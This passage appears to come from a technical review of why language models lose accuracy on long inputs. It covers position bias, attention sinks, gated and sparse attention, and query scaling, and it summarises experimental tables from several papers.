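Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that length itself does harm, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They placed the facts of a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens in between. When asked, Llama-3.1-8B recited the problem exactly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, but its accuracy on the same questions fell by 24%.

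They then masked all the irrelevant tokens, so the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The table shows how many percentage points performance fell compared with no added tokens.

| Task | Llama, no added tokens | Llama, loss at 30,000 | Mistral, no added tokens | Mistral, loss at 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 34.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 19.6 | 64.5 | 15.1 |
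| Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.8 | 21.1 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 7.9 |

Dilution and competition from the filler can't explain these losses, because masked tokens receive no attention. Du and colleagues relate the losses to a position bias that models acquire in training.

Yinuo Liu found a similar effect on MMLU, where Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. But in the code task, masking the filler did far more harm than leaving it visible. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.96 to 0.99 in accuracy with neutral filler visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with it masked.

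Yinuo Liu's explanation is that masking produces inputs that never occur in training. The model gets a few tokens, then a gap of thousands of positions with nothing to attend to, and then the question. The model may have seen such distances before, but ordinary text always has tokens in between. A masked input therefore doesn't show how much the same length of ordinary text would raise the loss. The effect also varies by model, since masking raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's loss by only 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

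The evidence is less complete for reasoning. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text and 53.9% when that text was masked. Yinuo Liu didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so the larger losses at 30,000 tokens could come from the gap, length or both.

Du and colleagues also tested the models with the facts directly before the question and blank space before both. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. But blank space may itself be harmful. In Yinuo Liu's test at 4,096 tokens, it reduced the MMLU score to 36.0%, far below the score with neutral text.

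*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. It tested nine models on school mathematics problems in inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems per condition. When the problem came last, after many other mathematics problems, accuracy was 86% to 100%, so a large amount of visible text before the facts and the question did little harm.

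Chuyifei Zhang and colleagues tested five models with the problem moved from the end of neutral prose to the middle. Three scored within four points of their results with the problem at the end, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 29 points at 32,000 tokens and 30 at 64,000. Neutral text can hurt reasoning in some models, at least when the problem is far from the end.

Competing text hurt performance more here too. When the problem was placed among other problems with worked solutions, Qwen2.5-7B lost 94 points at 64,000 tokens. Across the five models, 76% of wrong answers to a problem in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when the problem came last. In this test, the question moves with its facts, so some models may have solved the wrong problem without losing access to the right facts.

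### Evidence in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar loss in the middle. Models received 10 to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and were usually most accurate when that document came first or last. Moving it could lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by more than 20 points, and in the worst case the model did worse than the 56.1% it scored with no documents.

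Attention has a similar pattern. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, averaged attention over all heads and layers of Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama 2. Documents at the start and end received more attention, even after the team shuffled them. They then examined 712 trials where the answer document was in the middle and the model answered wrongly. In 74% of them, the document that most resembled the model's answer was in the half that received more attention. This links attention to which document the model used in individual failed trials. Because all the trials were failures, it doesn't show whether attention predicts failure.

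Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, asked Mistral-7B to look up one of 50 key-value pairs. The model's shallow layers attended to the start or end of the input, regardless of where the right pair was. Layers 15 to 20 attended to the right pair, but less so when it was in the middle, where accuracy was also lower. This difference in attention grew as the list got longer.

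Position encoding may not be the original cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a U-shaped pattern of influence for an untrained model without position encoding. The causal mask gives early tokens a large influence on the output, and the connections that carry a token's old representation past each layer favour the last token. Training can strengthen or weaken this pattern. In tests at up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models generally did best with evidence near the end of the input, and often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start.

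Newer models show much smaller position effects. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions in a test with 20 documents. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Accuracy still followed a slight U-shape across positions for most models, but it was more even for the DeepSeek models when they reasoned before answering.

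The comparison with 2023 probably overstates the improvement, because the earlier distractors were the passages a search system ranked as most relevant, whereas Yining Li and colleagues drew theirs at random. Chuyifei Zhang and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the surrounding text. Three of four newer models lost at most four points when the problem moved to the middle of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions. When the surrounding text was unanswered questions instead, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and length.

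### Attending to evidence and using it

When a model answers wrongly, most tests can't show whether the evidence got too little attention or later layers failed to use it. For example, *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found that models often answered synthetic questions correctly from the evidence alone but did much worse when a long text surrounded it. This comparison shows that the surrounding text made the answers worse, but not at which stage the model failed.

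In Du and colleagues' recitation test, the model recited and solved each problem in separate runs, and they didn't measure attention in either. The results therefore only suggest that the model had the evidence and failed to use it. A model that can copy a passage when asked may still give it little attention when solving the problem. Copying also requires finding only the next word at each step, while a direct answer may require several facts at once.

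They also had the model recite the relevant text and then solve the problem from a new, shorter prompt. This raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics with about 26,000 tokens of filler. We can't tell from this improvement which stage had failed, because the shorter prompt makes the facts easier both to attend to and to use.

Yinuo Liu's masked trials could show whether the model failed to attend to the evidence or failed after retrieving it. Masking removes competition from the filler, but the evidence can still lose attention to the sink or the question if the gap changes the logits. If attention on the evidence stayed high while accuracy halved, the failure must have come after retrieval. Liu recorded this attention in every condition and released the data for each trial, but the paper doesn't report it separately for masked inputs.

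When two codes conflict, the model may attend to both sentences, process both correctly and still choose the wrong one, so this failure fits neither description well. Real documents can cause the same difficulty. Yining Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without it. In 38% of them, the model without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. In another 28%, it had not cited the most relevant document.

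Measuring attention from a single query token, as Yinuo Liu did, can also miss evidence that a model used while reasoning. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) tested seven models on counting letters in a sequence. When the models reasoned first, they used the letters more evenly, but the final query still attended mainly to the first and last letters. It also attended to counts that the model had written while reasoning. The letters had affected the answer through those counts, so low attention on the original letters did not mean that the model had ignored them.

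Evidence mass predicts failure even less reliably when we compare different models. *LongCrafter* (2026) reports that models trained on its data retrieved facts almost perfectly at every position and also put the most attention on the evidence, measured as an average over all response tokens. In OlmPool, however, attention on the needle was at most slightly correlated with long-context scores. Models can differ in how much attention they need to retrieve a fact and in how well their later layers use that fact, so a mass that is enough for one model may be too little for another.

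## Intervention: what happens when the distribution of attention is changed

To test whether more attention on the evidence would have prevented an error, researchers change where a model's attention goes and measure the effect on its answers. A correlation between attention and error can't show this. The cleanest experiments change only the attention of a trained model. Others train a new model with a different attention mechanism, which may also change what the rest of the model learns.

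### Removing the sink from a trained model

The term "attention sink" comes from the oldest of these experiments. A model that generates text keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. Xiao and colleagues limited this cache to 1,024 tokens while Llama-2-13B processed a 65,000-token book.

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
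| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Losing so few tokens can do so much damage because softmax makes the attention weights sum to one. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.9. When the sink leaves the cache, the other weights, which summed to 0.1, must now sum to one, so each becomes ten times as large. The head, which had added almost nothing to the output, now adds an average of recent text at full weight.

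Removing the initial tokens can also harm a model that doesn't use RoPE. MPT-7B, which uses ALiBi, had a perplexity of 15 with four initial tokens and 460 without them. The increase was much smaller in two RoPE models, from about 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B and from about 12 to 22 in Pythia-12B. However, a model doesn't need the original opening of the text. Xiao and colleagues got almost the same perplexity as with the four initial tokens by using a slower method that recomputes all keys and values from the latest window at every step. The first token of each window can then presumably serve as the sink.

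Training determines which token a model depends on. Xiao and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters, one of them with an extra learned token at the start of every input. That model reached a perplexity of 18.0 with the extra token as its only initial token, and 1,235 without it. The ordinary model's perplexity rose from 18.1 with four initial tokens to 27.9 with none.

The main eviction experiment left the model's parameters unchanged, so it shows that trained models depend on their first tokens. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of attention weights, because eviction also removes those tokens' values and any positional information they supply. It also can't show whether a model trained to work without a sink would perform worse.

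### Fluent text without memory

With four initial tokens in the cache, models kept a stable perplexity over 4 million tokens, but they couldn't recall text that had left the cache. Xiao and colleagues tested this by streaming short lines and repeatedly asking about earlier ones. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a Llama 2 model whose context had been extended to 32,000 tokens.

| Distance to the answer, in tokens | Cache of 2,048 | Cache of 4,096 | Cache of 8,192 | Cache of 16,384 |
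|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.7 |
| 1,840 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 76.4 | 73.8 |
| 2,300 | 0 | 61.6 | 50.1 | 40.5 |
| 4,600 | 0 | 0 | 62.8 | 46.9 |
| 9,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.7 |
| 18,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy was zero whenever the answer was further back than the cache reached. Evidently the keys and values still in the cache didn't hold enough information about the answer, even though many of them came from tokens that had been able to attend to it before it left the cache. Predicting the next word of a book mostly requires recent text, so the loss barely affects perplexity.

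In the table's row for 2,300 tokens, the question and answer stay the same distance apart, but accuracy falls from 61.6% to 40.5% as the cache grows from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. The model's weights don't change either, so the additional older text must cause the drop. It could do so by diluting attention, by adding similar lines that compete with the answer, or by altering the representations of later tokens.

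### Training a model that doesn't need a sink

If heads use the sink to avoid adding anything to the output, a model with another way to do this shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by adding a gate after each head. The head first computes its attention weights and their weighted sum of values, $Y$, as usual. The gate then multiplies the current token's normalised representation, $X$, by a learned matrix $W_\theta$, and a sigmoid turns each result into a number between 0 and 1. Finally, each coordinate of the head's output is scaled by its own number:

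$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the learned matrix gives −4 for one coordinate of a head's output, the sigmoid turns this into 0.018, and the gate removes 98% of that coordinate. If the gate does this to every coordinate, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends. A head without a gate could get the same result by putting 98% of its attention on a sink whose value vector is zero.

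Qiu and colleagues compared several gates in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token. They trained each model on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One number per coordinate of each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
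| Same numbers for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values, before attention | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same numbers for every token | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Numbers always above 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The gate in the last row depends on the current token and adds as many parameters as the best gate, but it can never remove more than half of a head's output. With this gate, the sink stayed almost as large as in the model with no gate. This strongly supports the idea that heads use the sink to reduce their output.

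The table also shows that the gate does more than replace the sink. Sharing the gate across heads produced about 85% of the improvement in perplexity, although 30% of attention still went to the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to non-linearity. Without a gate, the matrix that produces the values and the matrix that processes the head's output act as a single linear map, which limits what they can compute. The gate made training more stable and allowed higher learning rates. It adds parameters, but in their smaller models the researchers kept the total constant by narrowing other layers.

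### Why the gated model did better on long inputs

For the long-context test, Qiu and colleagues used models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. They raised the RoPE base, trained the models on another 80 billion tokens with inputs 32,000 tokens long, and then used YaRN to extend the context length to 128,000 tokens without further training. The table shows the models' RULER scores.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
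|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, before YaRN | 88.9 | 79.5 | – | – |
| Gate, before YaRN | 90.6 | 79.8 | – | – |
| No gate, after YaRN | 82.9 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| Gate, after YaRN | 88.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Most of this gap comes from YaRN's change to the RoPE frequencies, which lowers the gated model's score much less, rather than from the greater length. At 32,000 tokens, the two models scored the same before YaRN was applied and 35 points apart afterwards.

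Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model with a sink relies on it to adjust its attention, and that the sink can't adapt when the frequencies change without retraining. This is plausible, but they don't report how much attention the first token received after YaRN. Rescaling seemed to preserve the sink in the Llama models discussed earlier. If YaRN also preserved it here, the gate's other effects, such as more stable training, would be a better explanation.

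These results can be reconciled with the matched training runs, where Bertsch and colleagues found that models with stronger sinks tended to score better on long inputs. None of those models had a gate. Without one, a weak sink may mean that heads with nothing to retrieve add information from irrelevant text to the output. A gate may prevent this even when the sink is weak. Consistent with this explanation, the average size of the heads' output fell from 0.71 before the gate to 0.05 after it, close to the size in the ungated model. So we can use sink mass to compare models with similar attention layers, but not to compare a gated model with an ungated one.

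Before YaRN was applied, retrieval scores at 32,000 tokens were equal with and without the sink. This is also evidence that the sink doesn't take attention away from relevant text, since removing it should otherwise have improved retrieval.

Rizwan and colleagues didn't reproduce the gate's effect on the sink in their one-million-parameter models. That result deserves little weight because sink mass varied widely between runs of their ungated model.

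### Sharpening attention in a finished model

The best test of dilution comes from *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, where scaling the queries restored needle retrieval in the full-attention HoPE model. The scaling changed only the sharpness of attention, not the model's weights or position encoding. It multiplied each query at position $p$ beyond the 8,192-token training length by $1+0.1\ln(p/8192)$, which is only 1.14 at 32,000 tokens and 1.28 at 128,000. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after scaling, with 100 examples for each task and length.

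| Length in tokens | One needle | Several keys | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 99 → 100 | 92 → 98 | 17 → 19 |
| 32,000 | 75 → 100 | 4 → 97 | 5 → 18 |
| 64,000 | 1 → 100 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 21 |
| 128,000 | 0 → 98 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 6 |

Scaling also roughly halved the change in entropy. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, average entropy for the same final tokens of the same passages changed by 1.66 nats without scaling and by 0.85 nats with it. Since the model was otherwise the same, its attention without scaling must have been too widely spread to retrieve the needle. The information was still available, and later layers could use it once the heads attended to it more sharply.

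Accuracy recovered much less on variable tracking, the RULER task with chains of assignments. It had fallen from 54% at 8,000 tokens to 17% at 16,000, where the needle tests were still nearly perfect. Scaling added only two points at 16,000 tokens, which is within the noise for 100 examples.

After scaling, the model found the right key among several in 97% of trials at 32,000 tokens, but variable tracking reached only 18%. Three independent lookups at the 97% rate would all succeed 91% of the time, so failure to find each assignment probably isn't the main reason for the low score. However, assignments may be harder to look up than keys, and each lookup depends on the result of the one before. Scaling every head by the same factor may also be wrong for this task, as it was for the NoPE model whose heads needed separate temperatures. Either way, sharper attention can restore retrieval without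 restoring a task that builds on it.

### Scaled and sparse attention in training

Scaling can also be applied during training. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* compared four models with 420 million parameters, each trained on 7 billion tokens in inputs of 2,048 tokens. One used ordinary softmax, and one used scalable softmax, which multiplies logits by a factor that grows with $\log n$. The other two used $\alpha$-entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, and one of these also used a learned multiplier that depends on length. In every model, half the heads used ALiBi and half used NoPE, so unfamiliar RoPE angles could not affect the results. The table shows accuracy on two RULER needle tasks and perplexity on scientific papers.

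| Attention | Easy needle, 2,000 tokens | Easy needle, 16,000 | Harder needle, 4,000 | Harder needle, 8,000 | Perplexity, 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 12.7 |
| Scalable softmax | 99.8 | 75.2 | 64.4 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| $\alpha$-entmax | 99.8 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| $\alpha$-entmax with scaling | 100.0 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 25.4 | 10.0 |

On the easy needle task at 16,000 tokens, exact zeros alone hardly helped, whereas scaling alone raised accuracy from 0.8% to 75.2%. This is consistent with the theory, because $\alpha$-entmax still spreads attention widely if many tokens have logits close to the highest. Exact zeros gave most of the improvement in perplexity, however, and scaling gave little, which is another case where perplexity was a poor guide to retrieval.

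The best method also varied between synthetic tasks. The researchers trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones. When the models had to recall values associated with keys in sequences of 65,000 tokens, $\alpha$-entmax with scaling scored 95.3%, scalable softmax 26.7% and softmax 3.0%. When they had to copy a sequence 64 times as long as those in training, scalable softmax scored 95.8%, $\alpha$-entmax with scaling 86.6% and softmax 85.5%. No method could sort sequences eight times the training length.

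These experiments support a weaker causal claim than scaling attention in a finished model does, because each model learned its queries, keys and later layers together with its attention function, and the learned multiplier could vary from token to token. The model with both changes was also better on some short text, with a perplexity of 41.6 on the Lambada benchmark compared with 52.4 for softmax. But all four models found the needle almost perfectly at 2,000 tokens, so the large differences at 16,000 are unlikely to come from better retrieval in general.

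### Searching ten thousand documents

Gollapudi and colleagues tested remedies on much longer inputs, using a 600-million-parameter model they trained to pick the relevant document from collections of 256. Each document has a random four-digit code, which the model gives as its answer. With 500 documents from MS MARCO, a set of web search queries and passages, the model's first answer was right for 95.8% of queries. With 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, this fell to 0.2%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which wasn't trained for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

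They attribute the collapse to dilution. In their measurements of layer 19, the length of the attention output vector fell by only 36%, while the content from other documents grew from 28% to 87% of that length, so the layer still added a strong signal, but mostly from the wrong documents.

In the six heads that did the retrieving, attention on the correct document fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, which lowered its odds against all the other documents by a factor of about 2,800. Having twenty times as many similar documents would account for only a factor of 20. The remaining factor of about 140 comes from a fall in the correct document's logits relative to those of the others.

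The correct document's highest logit itself dropped from 25.3 to 13.9. The query vector must have changed, because the document's keys stay the same however many other documents there are: each document attends only to itself and restarts its positions. The document's code did change with the size of the collection, but this shifted the logit by at most 0.17. Earlier layers compute the query vector from their own attention to the collection, so dilution in those layers may have weakened the match in layer 19. If so, dilution compounds from layer to layer and does far more damage than the formula for a single head suggests.

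Gollapudi and colleagues compared three remedies. The first adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator during training, as an artificial sink. The second, also applied during training, is scalable softmax. The third leaves the trained model unchanged, scores every document in layer 16, and lets later layers attend only to the 256 highest-scoring documents. The table shows the percentage of queries with a correct first answer. The dense retriever is a conventional search system that compares one vector for the query with one for each document.

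| Model | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 2,500 | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.8 | 43.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Artificial sink | 96.5 | 45.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Scalable softmax | 95.5 | 49.8 | 16.5 | 56.8 |
| Best 256 documents | 96.0 | 50.7 | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| Scalable softmax and best 256 | 95.5 | 50.0 | 20.5 | 72.5 |
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 52.8 | 20.2 | 79.5 |

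The artificial sink did little because adding a constant to the softmax denominator shrinks all of a head's weights by the same factor. The head's output gets smaller, but the correct document's share of it stays the same. A gate like that of Qiu and colleagues has the same limitation when it uses one number per head. It can suppress the output of a head that attends to nothing relevant, but it can't increase the weight of evidence relative to filler within a head.

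With 10,000 documents, scalable softmax raised attention on the correct document from 0.0018 to 0.0195. Even this small share was enough to answer 16.5% of the MS MARCO queries. Part of the benefit may come from retraining. On LIMIT, a test based on matching details in short biographies, the model with scalable softmax answered 50.1% of queries correctly with only 46 documents, compared with 35.4% for the unmodified model. Dilution is unlikely to explain this difference, because the collection was smaller than those used in training.

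Restricting attention to 256 documents gives the strongest causal evidence, since it changes only which documents the later layers can attend to. Removing the other 9,744 raised accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, from 0.5% to 78.5%. Those documents had therefore been preventing the model from answering correctly. Dilution of attention may not be the only reason, because 256 is also the number of documents the later layers could attend to in training.

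On MS MARCO, the correct document was among the 256 for 96% of queries, but the model chose it for only 19%. The 256 are the documents the model scored highest, so close competitors probably cause most of these errors. The dense retriever did no better than the two remedies combined, which suggests that many of the competitors are hard to tell apart by any method.

### Stable entropy without the evidence

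Restricting attention to part of the input helps only if that part contains the evidence. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* compared three sparse designs with full attention, using the HoPE encoding in all four. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and HiLS attend to a fixed number of chunks. DashAttention, by Huang and colleagues, chooses chunks with $\alpha$-entmax and has no fixed limit on their number. The table shows results for the single-needle task, and entropy measured on ordinary text.

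| Design | Change in entropy, 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | Evidence in the top eight chunks at 32,000 | Accuracy at 8,000 | Accuracy at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.66 nats | – | 100% | 75% |
| DashAttention | 1.03 nats | 22% | 85% | 13% |
| NSA | 0.22 nats | 35% | 89% | 25% |
| HiLS | 0.15 nats | 100% | 100% | 100% |

NSA's entropy changed little, but its accuracy fell from 89% to 25%. Entropy changed most in full attention, which still did much better than NSA. Keeping attention concentrated is therefore not enough if the model concentrates it on the wrong chunks. HiLS kept its entropy stable and continued to rank the evidence highly, and its accuracy on this task was still 99% at 512,000 tokens.

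The result for DashAttention seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' claim that the method doesn't disperse, but $\alpha$-entmax only allows a model to keep ignoring most chunks and doesn't guarantee that it will. In this small model, DashAttention could select more chunks as the input grew. Huang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to full attention at 75% sparsity in larger models that they trained further on long inputs. That is an easier test than running a model at four times its training length.

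The three sparse models learned different ways to summarise and select chunks, and the full-attention model doesn't select chunks at all. Scaling the queries of a single model therefore isolates the effect of entropy better than this comparison does. But the comparison does show that a model can avoid spreading its attention and still miss the evidence, because its selector ranks other chunks higher.
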